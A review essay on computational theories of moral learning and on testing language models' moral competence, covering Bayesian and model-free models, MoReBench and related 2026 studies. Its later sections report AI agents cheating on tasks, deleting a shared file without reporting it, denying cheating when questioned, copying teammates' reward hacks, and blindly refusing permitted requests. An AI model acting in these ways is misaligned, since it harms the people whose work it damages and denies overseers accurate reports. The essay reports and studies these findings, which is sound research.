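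Radkani and colleagues wrote stories about invented societies to control what participants believed beforehand. In one, Paji catches Tudo "daxing" and can take away all, half or none of Tudo's jats. In the first experiment, which had 358 participants, punishment strongly increased the belief that daxing was wrong among those who were unsure about daxing and thought Paji cared about justice. It had much less effect on those who thought Paji didn't particularly care about justice or who already had firm views on daxing. Participants who believed that daxing was harmless thought worse of Paji for punishing it.

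The researchers then fixed the model's parameters and used it to predict the answers of 896 new participants in two further experiments. In these, the authority could be the target's ally or competitor, or could gain or lose by punishing. The comparison models were regressions, which add up features of the punishment, such as its harm to the target. The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual changes of belief, with the better of the two main regressions in the last column:

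| Belief about | Bayesian model | Best regression |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongness of the act | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Authority's concern for justice | 0.77 | 0.45 |
| Authority's bias | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Authority's selfishness | 0.65 | 0.49 |

This is some of the best evidence for Bayesian models of moral inference, because the model had to predict new people's answers in new circumstances. But the regressions it was compared with could not represent how a belief about the authority changes what a punishment implies about the act. A more flexible learner might have picked that up. Participants also judged authorities who acted against their own interests to be more just, and unjust authorities to be more selfish, than the Bayesian model predicted. Perhaps a good or bad impression of one trait influenced their view of another.

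In a last experiment, participants saw Paji harshly punish four people on consecutive days. One group initially thought daxing was wrong, and a second was unsure but trusted Paji. Both ended up thinking that daxing was wrong and Paji was just. A third group initially thought daxing was harmless. After the four punishments, it still differed from the first group by 2 points on a seven-point scale of wrongness, and the two groups now also differed by about 1.7 points on whether Paji cared about justice. The model had predicted both the agreement between the first two groups and the disagreement between the first and third. So people who move further apart after seeing the same events are not necessarily reasoning badly.

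### Changing one's mind about bad people

Siegel, Mathys and colleagues (2018), in *Beliefs about bad people are volatile*, studied how impressions of character change over time. Participants predicted the choices of two agents who could earn money by giving someone else painful electric shocks. The bad agent would give a shock for 43 pence, while the good one wanted £2.40. After each prediction, participants learned whether they had been right.

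Yu, Siegel and Crockett (2018), in *Modeling Morality in 3‐D*, explain the learning rule behind the Bayesian model. Apart from a scaling factor, it is

μ_new = μ_old + σ × δ

Here μ is the learner's estimate of how averse the agent is to causing harm, δ is the error in her last prediction, and σ is her uncertainty. If her estimate is 0.5 and the error is −0.4, she lowers it to 0.3 when σ is 0.5, but only to 0.46 when σ is 0.1. A simpler model gives every error the same weight, regardless of uncertainty. The Bayesian model predicted participants' answers better than this simpler one.

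However, participants changed their minds more readily about the bad agent and said they were less certain of their impression. Siegel and colleagues had matched the evidence so that an ideal Bayesian observer would learn about both agents almost identically. On their measure of how changeable beliefs are, the gap between the agents was 0.43 for participants in the first study and 0.015 for the ideal observer. A gap of 0.5 corresponds to a difference of about 20 percent in the variance of the learner's beliefs. People did not show this asymmetry when they judged good and bad basketball players, but their beliefs about a morally bad agent's basketball skills were also more changeable. In a study of 364 people in which the agents changed their behavior partway through, participants revised their opinions more when a bad agent improved than when a good agent did.

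Siegel and colleagues suggest that signs of a threat make people uncertain, and that this uncertainty helps them forgive someone they have misjudged. They caution that taking money to give mild shocks is a minor wrong, and that impressions of murderers may follow a different pattern.

When the researchers asked 30 people to predict how most people would choose, their answers fell about midway between the two agents. This counts against a simple Bayesian explanation, that people assume others are decent and so find the bad agent surprising. *A Social Inference Model of Idealization and Devaluation* (2023) offers a different Bayesian model that predicts the same asymmetry. So people depart from one Bayesian model, but at least two others can explain the departure. Critics of the approach regard this kind of flexibility as its main weakness.

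### Predicting verdicts in the Moral Machine

The Moral Machine offers much more data, though about people's existing moral preferences and not about how they learned them. Visitors to the website decide whom a self-driving car should kill when its brakes fail, usually in 13 dilemmas per session. Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, assumed that each respondent puts weights on 18 features, such as being young, being a doctor or crossing on a red light. The more the total for one side exceeds the total for the other, the more likely he is to save that side. The weights of respondent i vary around those of his group:

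w_i ~ Normal(w_group, Σ)

Σ describes how much the weights vary between people and which weights correlate. For instance, someone who gives great weight to infants probably also gives great weight to pregnant women.

Kim and colleagues trained the hierarchical model on eight answers from each person, using between 4 and 128 people at a time, and predicted each person's next five answers. Eight answers are too few to determine 18 weights, so the model also has to rely on what it has learned about other people. It did better than a model with the same weights for everyone, which shows that individual differences matter. It also did better than a model that learned about each person separately, and this advantage grew as more people were added, because only the hierarchical model could use other people's answers to interpret each person's own.

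Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, analyzed 15.2 million judgments about dilemmas with pedestrians on both sides. Their simplest models either gave each type of character a value or applied two rules, a penalty for swerving and one for crossing illegally. They compared these with a neural network that received the same facts but could combine them in any way:

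| Model | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Rules only | 63.0% |
| Values of characters only | 71.9% |
| Values and rules | 75.6% |
| Neural network | 76.8% |
| Values and rules, after revision | 76.8% |
| Most common answer to each dilemma | 80.4% |

The network did worse than the simple models with small samples, but with millions of answers it beat the best of them by 1.2 percentage points, a quarter of the distance to the ceiling in the last row.

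Agrawal and colleagues used the network to find what the simple model had missed. The raw data can mislead even when the sample is large. In one dilemma, 99 percent of 649 respondents chose to kill four people to save a dog and three cats, but in 44 similar dilemmas only 11 to 26 percent did so. The researchers therefore looked for cases where the simple model disagreed with the network, which had learned from all the dilemmas together. The simple model sometimes predicted that respondents would sacrifice a person who was crossing illegally to save an animal, because it added the penalties for illegal crossing and for swerving. Most respondents saved the person. Over four rounds, the researchers added this preference and other distinctions to the simple model, which made it as accurate as the network.

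New experiments with about 2,000 people supported three of the discoveries. For example, when participants chose between saving a person and saving a dog, they saved criminals 11 to 28 percent less often than other people. They also tended to excuse children who crossed the street illegally, unless an adult was with them.

The comparison suggests that built-in structure is most useful when data are scarce, and that a network can discover much of the same structure when data are plentiful. But it doesn't show which way people learn. The revised model succeeded because researchers chose good features, and it doesn't explain how people come to care about those features. The ceiling also shows how much it matters who is answering. About one answer in five differs from the majority's answer to the same dilemma, and a model that ignores the respondent can't predict those answers. Kim and colleagues'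 model takes the respondent into account, so it might predict some of them.

### Stored aversions to harm

The models so far assume that people think about outcomes, rules or motives. Model-free learning, with which Cushman explains the reluctance to push the man off the footbridge, needs none of these. He and Molly Crockett proposed it as a source of intuitions against harm in separate papers in 2013. After each reward or punishment r, the stored value Q of an act changes:

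Q_new(a) = Q_old(a) + η × [r − Q_old(a)]

Suppose a small boy shoves other children, and their tears and his mother's anger amount to a punishment of −10 each time. If his learning rate η is 0.2, the value of shoving falls from 0 to −2, then to −3.6, then to −4.9. The model-based value of an act comes instead from its likely outcomes:

Q(a) = [sum of P(o | a) × V(o) over every outcome o]

where V(o) is the value of outcome o. If a shove would save five lives, its model-based value rises immediately, while its stored value remains −4.9. On this view, people who hesitate on the footbridge feel both values at once.

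Cushman extended the idea to means and side effects. Someone who plans to stop a trolley with a man's body has to make hitting him an intermediate goal, unlike someone who hits him as a side effect, and that goal may have its own negative stored value. Crockett added a reflexive system that avoids whatever predicts punishment. Greene later used model-free learning to argue against trusting some intuitions.

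There is evidence that typically harmful acts feel bad even when people know no one will be hurt. In 2012, Cushman and others had people perform pretend violence, such as hitting a fake leg with a hammer. These participants' blood vessels constricted more than those of people who only watched or who made similar movements without the pretense. Predicted harm can't easily explain this difference, because the participants knew the acts were harmless.

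Crockett's later experiments suggest that people also weigh outcomes. In work that Yu and colleagues review, participants could earn extra money by accepting extra shocks for themselves or for someone else. The model that best described their choices gave the harmful option a value of

V = (1 − κ) × Δm − κ × Δs

where Δm is the extra money, Δs is the number of extra shocks, and κ is the person's aversion to harm. When κ is 0.6, a single shock isn't worth it for £1 (0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2) but is for £2 (0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2). A single stored value for "shocking someone" would not produce such trade-offs. Most participants wanted more money to shock a stranger than to shock themselves. In those with the largest difference, a brain region that responds to reward reacted less to money earned from other people's pain. Yu and colleagues conclude that moral norms make ill-gotten gains less tempting in the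 first place, so that people don't constantly have to resist them.

The punishment experiments are harder for a purely model-free theory to explain. If punishment only lowered the stored value of daxing, it would not matter whether Paji was fair or was Tudo's friend. But participants gave considered opinions about imaginary acts, and model-free learning might still explain the discomfort people feel when they are about to push someone.

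### Objections to Bayesian models of the mind

Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis argued in 2012 that Bayesian psychologists can adjust a model's priors and other assumptions until it fits the data, and seldom check whether a simpler model would fit just as well. Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis added in 2013 that researchers tend to report the tasks on which people look rational, and to change their assumptions from one task to the next.

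This could happen in moral psychology. Suppose two examples favor a narrow rule over a wide one by 4 to 1, and 20 percent of people choose the wide rule. A modeler can explain this result by giving the two rules equal priors. If 69 percent had chosen the wide rule, the modeler could have explained that by giving it a prior of 90 percent.

Defenders such as Griffiths and Tenenbaum reply that Bayesian inference is a framework for building theories, and that each theory built with it can fail. The best moral studies limit the modeler's freedom. Tan and Ong measured the priors and likelihoods instead of choosing them, and Radkani and colleagues fixed their parameters before predicting new experiments. Partington and colleagues' island results show that such a theory can fail, since no single prior could explain the answers for all three group sizes. Researchers still choose the hypotheses, though,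 and one can reject moral nativism without accepting their models. Fu (2023), in *Do we have a unified moral faculty?*, argues that people learn morality through general learning processes but are not Bayesian learners.

Another objection is that exact Bayesian inference would take too long. A newcomer working out which of 30 possible norms hold in a town faces 2^30 combinations, or more than a billion, and each further norm doubles the number. Bayesians answer that people approximate, perhaps by considering a few hypotheses drawn at random, with more probable ones drawn more often. Iris van Rooij and others have countered that good approximations are also intractable for many such problems. The Bayesian reply therefore works only if something first narrows the set of hypotheses. Partington and colleagues accept this, and suggest that labels such as "Hibble" and "Glerk" help by drawing attention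 to a few plausible rules. A full theory would also have to explain how people narrow the options when nobody supplies labels.

A model can also match a group's average answers without describing anyone in it. Suppose the share of people who believe in a norm rises from 20 to 40, 60 and 80 percent over four examples. Each person may have switched from disbelief to belief at a different point, even though the average looks like gradual learning. Tan and Ong recognize this problem and suggest that some of their participants, who varied widely, may have had different theories of norms altogether. *A pluralistic framework for the psychology of norms* goes further and argues that the mechanisms behind norms vary from norm to norm and person to person. The universalization experiments, where most participants never changed their answers, also fit this view.

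Siegel and colleagues avoided the problem by fitting their model to each participant's predictions separately. But in their second study they excluded 87 of the 253 online recruits because they had predicted the agents' choices worse than chance. Some of those people were probably not paying attention, while others may have been learning in a way the model doesn't describe.

### Predictions that would separate the accounts

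Researchers could test the size principle by changing only what people are told about where the examples came from. One group would hear that a teacher chose four violations to illustrate a rule, and another that a security camera happened to record the same four. A Bayesian learner should infer a narrower rule from the teacher's examples, while a learner that merely associates features of an act with disapproval should infer the same rule from both. Fei Xu and Tenenbaum found the Bayesian pattern in 2007 when children and adults learned new words.

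Model-free learning predicts that people will remain averse to an action after the reason for the aversion is gone. To test this, participants could learn through practice that a button hurts another player, and then see the experimenter disconnect it. If they still hesitate to press it, and the hesitation fades only after many harmless presses, they are probably relying on a stored value. The theory also predicts that people will feel little discomfort about a harmful act that they have only read about and that resembles nothing they have done or seen.

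Researchers could test whether individuals reason as the averages suggest by measuring each person's priors and likelihoods and then predicting that person's next answer. If people update as Bayesians, the same evidence should move someone who is unsure much further than someone who is nearly certain. A person who follows a rule of thumb, such as believing in a norm once she has seen three people obey it, would change her mind at the same point whatever her prior.

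Neural networks are harder to tell apart from Bayesian learners, because training can give the networks the same expectations. The most useful comparison would follow Radkani and colleagues' but replace the regressions with a flexible network. The network would learn from the first experiment alone and then predict what people infer when the authority is the target's friend or rival. If it did as well as the Bayesian model, researchers would no longer need to assume explicit motives to predict these judgments. If it did well only after training on thousands of such cases, the assumption would still help explain how people make these judgments from so few.

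## Whether language models have moral competence

Language models are the largest test so far of whether a learner can acquire moral competence from data. They were trained on far more text about right and wrong than Delphi was. UAB Reporter (2026), a university news service, quotes the philosopher Joshua May on recent studies in which many people preferred an AI's ethical reasoning even to that of the *New York Times*'s Ethicist column. May doesn't think this makes the models moral experts. Giving good advice is moral performance, and a model could do it without moral competence, which requires reaching a verdict because of the considerations that bear on it.

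In February 2026, May, Sydney Levine, Julia Haas of Google DeepMind and others published a roadmap in *Nature* for testing models' moral competence.

### What a test has to rule out

If a model was trained on much of the internet, its training data probably included the standard dilemmas and commentary on them. The model may therefore imitate the form of good moral reasoning without having stable commitments, which Haas and colleagues call the facsimile problem. They recommend testing models on unfamiliar cases, designed so that a model can't succeed by giving the answer the questioner seems to want. One of their cases involves artificial insemination and complicated family relationships. A model that relied on similar wording in familiar discussions might condemn it as incest, even if the usual objections to incest didn't apply.

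They also recommend asking the same question in several ways. In one study they cite, models gave different and sometimes opposite answers to identical questions, depending on whether the models had to choose from a list or write a short reply.

Moral questions also involve many considerations at once. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong, but not if the lie protects a surprise party, and it makes no difference whether one lies on a Monday or a Tuesday. A competent model should respond to the party and ignore the day. A simple score for this would be

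D = P(verdict changes | a relevant feature changes) − P(verdict changes | an irrelevant feature changes)

If a model changes its verdict in 80 of 100 pairs of cases when the party is added and in 10 of 100 when the day changes, D is 0.7. D is 0 for a model that always gives the same verdict and for one that changes its verdict at random.

Finally, what counts as appropriate varies between cultures and areas of life. Haas and colleagues think no clever test can solve this problem, and that it may take a global effort to develop evaluations for particular cultures. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the related difficulty that one model can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives instead of a stable one of its own.

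The same overview points out that some people reserve the term "moral competence" for agents capable of responsibility and concern for others. Current models lack competence in that strong sense. Haas and colleagues use a weaker sense, which a system without feelings could in principle satisfy. May doesn't believe today's models satisfy it, but he thinks future ones might.

### Finding what matters among irrelevant details

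In one published dilemma, a doctor in a war-torn country has two patients in critical condition, a child and an elderly person, and enough medicine for only one. The writer had already picked out the facts that matter, which people have to do for themselves in real life.

Kilov and colleagues gave 12 published moral dilemmas to 22 members of the public and six models: GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3. Each person and model listed the relevant features, said how important they were and why, reached a verdict, and named any further information that would help. Another 590 people compared pairs of answers. No model did significantly worse than the public on any of the five skills. GPT-4o was best at identifying relevant features, where an assessor had about a 58 percent chance of preferring its answer to the human one.

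In a second experiment, the researchers wrote 12 new cases that included irrelevant details and avoided loaded words such as "steal". Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chance of identifying the relevant features better than the human answer did fell from 53 to 41 percent. Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 also did significantly worse than the public, while the other three models did about as well. Once they had listed the features, all six were as good as people at giving reasons and drawing conclusions.

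The comparison was somewhat unfair to the models. Kilov and colleagues picked the best of several human answers to each case, but used the first answer from each model. The new cases were both unfamiliar and cluttered, so either change could explain the drop. Professional philosophers' answers scored no better than the public's, which may mean that philosophers have no advantage or that the assessors couldn't recognize it.

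The philosopher Seth Lazar, whose lab ran these experiments, now thinks models have largely overcome the weakness. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, he describes a later study with 1,000 generated cases, ranging from intimate relationships to public life. Models listed the relevant features of each case, then listed them again after the researchers added irrelevant details, a surrounding chat or other distractions. The two lists largely agreed, but the distractions completely threw off a tiny model with half a billion weights.

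Lazar concludes that models can reliably spot what matters in a written case, though he acknowledges that the test may be too easy. Agreement between the lists shows that a model is consistent, but a model that overlooked the same fact both times would also pass. A model could also list the same facts each time and still reach different verdicts. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, cite work by Shaw and others in which irrelevant emotional context shifted models' moral judgments by more than 30 percent, even in fairly clear cases.

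### Scoring the reasoning

Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar complain in *Beyond Verdicts* that most evaluations look only at whether a model's verdicts match people's. *MoReBench* (2025), by Yu Ying Chiu, Levine and others, scores the reasoning instead. It has 1,000 dilemmas and 23,018 expert-written criteria for what a good analysis should include. An automated judge decides whether a model's analysis meets each criterion, and more important criteria carry more weight. For example, an answer that meets criteria weighted 3 and 2 but misses one weighted 1 scores 5/6, or 83 percent.

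Strong models scored about 60 to 75 percent. *Language Model Moral Competence*, a literature survey from Lazar's MINT lab covering work up to 2025, reports that models on average met 77.5 percent of the criteria about avoiding harm but only 41.5 percent of those about logical reasoning. It concludes that models have learned which conclusions sound defensible without learning the processes people use to reach them.

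Zhu and Lazar are much more optimistic. They point out that nobody knows what a philosopher would score on MoReBench, because the philosophers wrote criteria and the models wrote analyses. Even a good analysis leaves out many considerations. So they asked models to write criteria for 100 of the dilemmas, and measured how much of the philosophers' lists the models' lists covered:

| Model | Share of expert criteria covered by the model's own list | Score for the model's written analysis |
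|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2% | 53.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2% | 54.4% |

Zhu and Lazar also found fault with the philosophers' criteria. Some combined two demands, such as requiring a response to be "suitable and humane". Under the benchmark's instructions, a criterion should describe what most good answers would include, but 44 percent were too closely tied to one line of argument. When Zhu and Lazar had AI models rewrite these, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3 percent.

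This is a good reason not to treat 70 percent as a poor grade, but weaker evidence that the models reason well. The list from Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, covered nearly as much as Gemini 2.5 Pro's. A long enough list of general considerations, such as honesty, consent and the effects on third parties, may cover much of what a philosopher would write about almost any dilemma. Researchers could check this by scoring each list against the criteria for a different dilemma. If the coverage stayed high, the lists would show little understanding of the particular case. The rewriting also made the criteria more general and therefore easier to meet.

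Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that their method can't show whether a model's recommendation follows from its reasons. The people in the trolley studies reached firm verdicts but could rarely explain them, whereas a model can produce dozens of reasons on request. It is hard to tell whether any of those reasons led to its verdict. MINT cites a study by Samway and others, who gave 640 variants of the trolley problem to more than 50 models. The models appealed more to duties when they reasoned before answering, and more to consequences when they explained an answer afterwards. At least some of those explanations probably don't describe how the model reached its answer, which is also true of many explanations people give.

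### Biases and amplified preferences

Models make some of the distinctions that people make. MINT reviews research by Fränken and others in which GPT-4 and Claude 2 judged harm less permissible when it was a means than when it was a side effect. A computer program had generated the dilemmas, so the models couldn't simply have memorized the answers, though their training data surely included discussions of the distinction.

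But models also respond to things that shouldn't matter. Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder reported in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025 that language models favor doing nothing over acting even more strongly than people do. Most of the models they tested also leaned toward answering "no", so the wording of a question could reverse their advice. For example, a model might answer "no" both to a nurse who asks whether she should report a colleague and to a nurse in the same situation who asks whether she should keep quiet. Cheung and colleagues traced these biases mainly to post-training, so the biases may not reflect what models learned about morality from text.

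Models can also exaggerate preferences that people hold only moderately. MINT describes a test of 52 models on the Moral Machine's dilemmas about self-driving cars. Features that changed people's choices by about 60 percentage points changed GPT-4's by more than 90. A model could exaggerate in this way without holding any mistaken moral belief. If 60 percent of people would save one group and 40 percent the other, a model that always gives the most popular answer will save the first group every time. It would match the majority but misrepresent how divided people are.

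### Whether a model's values fit together

Someone who says she values fairness should usually object when people are treated unfairly. MINT reports that in a 2024 study by Nunes and others, GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 answered consistently within a questionnaire on abstract values and within one on concrete cases. But their abstract values explained only 1 to 10 percent of the variation in their concrete judgments, compared with 17 to 38 percent for people.

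Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested a more basic kind of coherence on newer models. They built 100 ladders, each a series of seven statements that describe more and more of something good, or less and less of something bad. One might start with the freedom to criticize the government among friends and work up to the freedom to do so on national television. The researchers paired each statement with 30 unrelated ones and asked models 20 times which of the two they preferred. If a model prefers criticism among friends to, say, a free holiday, it should prefer criticism on television to the holiday at least as often. The model passes for a given ladder and comparison statement if

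p_1 ≤ p_2 ≤ … ≤ p_7

where p_k is how often it chooses step k of the ladder. One dip is enough to fail.

The base version of GLM-4.5, trained only to predict text, passed 10.1 percent of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, at 80.1 percent with step-by-step reasoning switched on, and the average was 59.5 percent. Larger models didn't reliably do better. GPT-5.4 passed 58.6 percent of the time with reasoning, but its smaller version, GPT-5.4 Mini, passed 74.3 percent. The models put two steps of the same ladder in the right order about 97 percent of the time, so the failures don't seem to come from confusion about the ladders.

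The difference between 10 and 80 percent probably exaggerates how much more coherent the best models are, because the pass rate partly measures how firmly a model sticks to one answer. A model that chooses the ladder's statement every time passes, since its seven numbers never fall. Claude Opus 4.6's choices changed little from step to step. With reasoning on, only 58 percent of its series showed a statistically reliable trend, the lowest figure of any model. The base model showed one in 87 percent of its series, so it generally responded to the steps in an orderly way and failed because of small dips.

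The differences between topics are more informative. On average, models with reasoning passed 89 percent of the time on statements about life and species, but only 43 percent on religion and 39 percent on personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the models are reproducing disagreements in the text they learned from. Lazar hypothesizes that post-training gives a model a stable character only in situations like those it covered, and that elsewhere the model falls back on the many conflicting characters it picked up from text. His lab has not yet tested this. If he is right, a model's good behavior on familiar questions is poor evidence of how it will behave in new situations.

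### Rules that don't deserve obedience

Morally competent people also know when to set a rule aside. Suppose a tenant asks how to get around a housing policy that discriminates against families with children. A model that has learned to refuse requests to break rules might turn her down without considering whether the policy is fair. Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) call this "blind refusal" in their paper of that name.

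The researchers generated 1,290 requests for help evading rules. Some of the rules were just. Others came from someone with no right to make them, were unfair in themselves, had been applied unfairly, or called for an exception. They discarded cases where a reasonable person might defend the rule, or where a model would have had a separate reason to refuse. They then collected answers from models in the Claude 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1, Grok 4, Qwen 3.5, GLM 5 and Nemotron 3 families.

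The models refused 75.4 percent of the requests in which the rule didn't deserve obedience. They discussed the reason for breaking the rule in 57.5 percent of cases. If both figures cover the same answers, at least 32.9 percent of the answers must have discussed the reason and refused anyway.

A high refusal rate alone doesn't show incompetence, because a model might refuse even more often when the rule is just. The relevant measure is D, the difference between the two rates. Lazar reports that the GPT models refused at nearly the same high rate whether or not the rule was just, so their D was close to 0. Grok also discriminated poorly, but it erred by helping with many requests it should have refused. Claude and Gemini discriminated noticeably better.

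Someone can also recognize a reason and still refuse to act on it. A bank clerk may agree that a rule is absurd but refuse to help a customer get around it, because she has instructions and can't check the customer's story. Lazar himself attributes the refusals to post-training, and partly to the rules that OpenAI publishes for its models' behavior. The results therefore count more against the models' conduct than against their moral understanding.

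### Moral concepts inside the network

To find out whether a model's verdict depends on the right considerations, researchers can also look inside it. When a model processes a sentence, its units produce a long list of numbers, h. A probe is a small classifier that tries to predict something about the sentence from these numbers:

P(wrong) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + w · h)))

The weights w define a direction in the space of possible lists, and w · h measures how far the sentence lies along it. A good probe should put "killing time" and "killing a neighbor" far apart, even though they share a verb. In 2022, Patrick Schramowski and others reported that one such direction in BERT, an early Google language model, roughly followed people's ratings of what one should and shouldn't do.

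Such a result shows that the network contains information about moral opinions, but not that it uses the information when it answers. To test whether it does, researchers change the numbers along the direction while the network is running and see whether its answers change.

Pattison and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zhao and others, which found that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from whether to refuse it. When Zhao and colleagues pushed a model's activity along the refusal direction, it tended to refuse without judging the request more harmful. This result fits the pattern of blind refusal, since a model could correctly assess a tenant's request as harmless and still turn her down. It also shows that a correct refusal isn't necessarily evidence of competence, because something other than the model's assessment of harm may have produced it.

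Harmfulness is only one moral consideration, and it is less subtle than promises, consent or desert. Researchers could run a more demanding test by looking for a direction in the model's activations that represents consent and suppressing it. A competent model should then stop distinguishing surgery from assault, but should still classify breaking a promise as wrong. If its verdicts on surgery stayed the same, they would depend on something else, perhaps words like "hospital".

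### Knowing what is right and doing it

Lazar distinguishes analytical competence, the ability to recognize and understand reasons, from practical competence, the disposition to act on them. Someone can have either without the other. For example, an embezzler may be able to explain why embezzling is wrong.

Almost all the research above concerns analytical competence, and the newest models in it date from early 2026. There are more recent results on conduct, because developers and customers want to know whether AI agents will cheat on their work. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives an example. Someone asked an agent to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared.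 It deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting what it had done. The table combines Gray Swan's own figures with others that InternetUA, in *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, gives for the same test:

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
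| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

All of these models could probably explain why it is wrong to delete a colleague's work. If so, differences in moral knowledge can't account for such a wide range of scores. The low scores are good for users of the models at the top of the table, but they are evidence of performance rather than competence. A model might cheat rarely because its developers trained it not to, or because it detects that it is being tested. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private, so the models are unlikely to have learned the right behavior from the test itself.

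Models may sometimes lack the knowledge too. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute published results for five models on cybersecurity tasks with explicit rules. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, rates of attempted cheating ranged from 7.8 percent of runs for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) adds that when the institute questioned the models afterwards, they often failed to admit what they had done, and described it as wrong less than half the time. A model that can explain why cheating is wrong in general may not recognize its own shortcut as cheating, but its answers alone can't show whether it failed to recognize this or recognized it and said otherwise.

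A model's conduct also depends on what other agents do. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. The agents could see their teammates' earlier work. When there was no earlier work to see and the agents knew that any work that passed the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent cheated. Among those who had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 percent did. On a new problem with no earlier work to see, 70 percent of these agents cheated, compared with 32 percent of agents who had not seen a cheat.

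Part of this could be reasonable inference, since people also conclude that a norm is weak when they see someone break it and nobody objects. But by the same reasoning, seeing a cheat rejected should strengthen belief in the norm, as an objection did for Tan and Ong's participants. Vaid found instead that most agents copied a cheat even when the record labeled it as rejected. They seem to have imitated their teammates more than they learned the rules from them.

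### Telling competence from imitation

A good test result is stronger evidence of competence when an imitator would be less likely to get it. Suppose a competent model would judge a well-known dilemma appropriately 95 percent of the time, and an imitator that had read the commentary would do so 90 percent of the time. For someone who starts with even odds, a good answer raises the probability of competence only to 51 percent. Now suppose the test is a new pair of cases that differ in one relevant feature, and that a competent model would get both right 90 percent of the time and an imitator 30 percent. Passing one such test raises the probability to 75 percent, and passing three raises it to 96 percent. The last figure assumes that the tests are independent, which they may not be if all three pairs are built from the same template, because an imitator might pass them all with the same trick.

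Another approach is to look for structure in a model's judgments instead of comparing them with people's. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) proposes measuring competence this way before deciding which values a model should have. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tests for one kind of structure, transitivity. A model that ranks honesty above loyalty and loyalty above politeness should also rank honesty above politeness. Such tests don't require choosing whose verdicts are correct, but a consistent bigot would pass them, so structure can be at most part of competence.

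Demanding perfection would also be unreasonable. People contradict themselves, and few who read about both Ned and Oscar judged them differently. Lazar replies that people's inconsistency does less damage because laws, institutions and other people's disapproval restrain them. That is a good reason to hold powerful AI systems to a higher standard before relying on them, but it doesn't show that competence itself requires more of a machine than of a person. By ordinary standards, the better models of 2026 probably have considerable analytical competence in written cases. There is much weaker evidence that their judgments are coherent and stable, or that those judgments guide what the models do.

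An experiment that varied both the case and the model's role would test all of this. For example, the model could process expense claims for a company. In half the cases, an employee's claim would be late because she missed a fair deadline, and in the other half because the company secretly moved the deadline after she filed. The researchers would also vary irrelevant details, such as her job title and the weather on her trip. Sometimes they would ask the model what the company ought to do, and sometimes they would let it decide the claim itself, with no sign that anyone was watching. A competent model should treat the two kinds of late claim differently, ignore the irrelevant details, and pay the claims that it says the company ought to pay. A model that gave the right advice but rejected every late claim would resemble the embezzler, who can explain why his own actions are wrong.

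## Whether learned intuitions deserve trust

Many tests of machines' moral judgment use people's judgments as the standard, which makes sense only if people's intuitions are trustworthy. On the Bayesian account, people learn moral rules sensibly from the evidence they have. On Railton's account, their intuitions draw on rich models of the social world. If either is right, one might expect intuitions to be evidence about right and wrong. Joshua Greene accepts much of this psychology but thinks people trust their moral intuitions far too much.

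### Railton's case for intuition

Railton (2014), in *The affective dog and its rational tale*, describes a defense lawyer in a murder trial. Her evidence is overwhelming, but she senses that she is failing to reach the jury. She increasingly feels that she should drop her usual detached style, so she speaks to the jurors from the heart and wins. She couldn't have explained the feeling at first, but it drew on years of watching how people react.

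Railton uses the story to challenge the popular view that intuitions are fast, fixed alarms. He thinks the affective system, which produces feelings, learns flexibly and keeps a detailed, up-to-date map of how good or bad a person's options are.

"Learning" implies success, since nobody can learn something false, such as that Paris is in Spain. In his 2017 article, Railton therefore looks for a standard of success that doesn't assume any particular moral theory. He proposes six marks of a moral point of view: it is impartial, general and consistent, it doesn't rest on anybody's special authority, it guides thought and action, and it takes account of harm and benefit to everyone affected. He argues that ordinary learning leads children toward all six.

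His argument starts from the need to predict other people. A toddler can't use her own wishes to predict what adults will do, so she has to represent theirs. An adult who plays favorites may be giving her the sweets today, but favorites change, so it helps her to notice the favoritism itself. As children grow, they become more willing to believe a reliable stranger over a less reliable caregiver. By the age of three or four, they treat moral wrongs as more serious than breaches of social rules, and they resist hurting someone even when an authority figure makes a new rule requiring it. Few parents are likely to have trained their children to draw this distinction.

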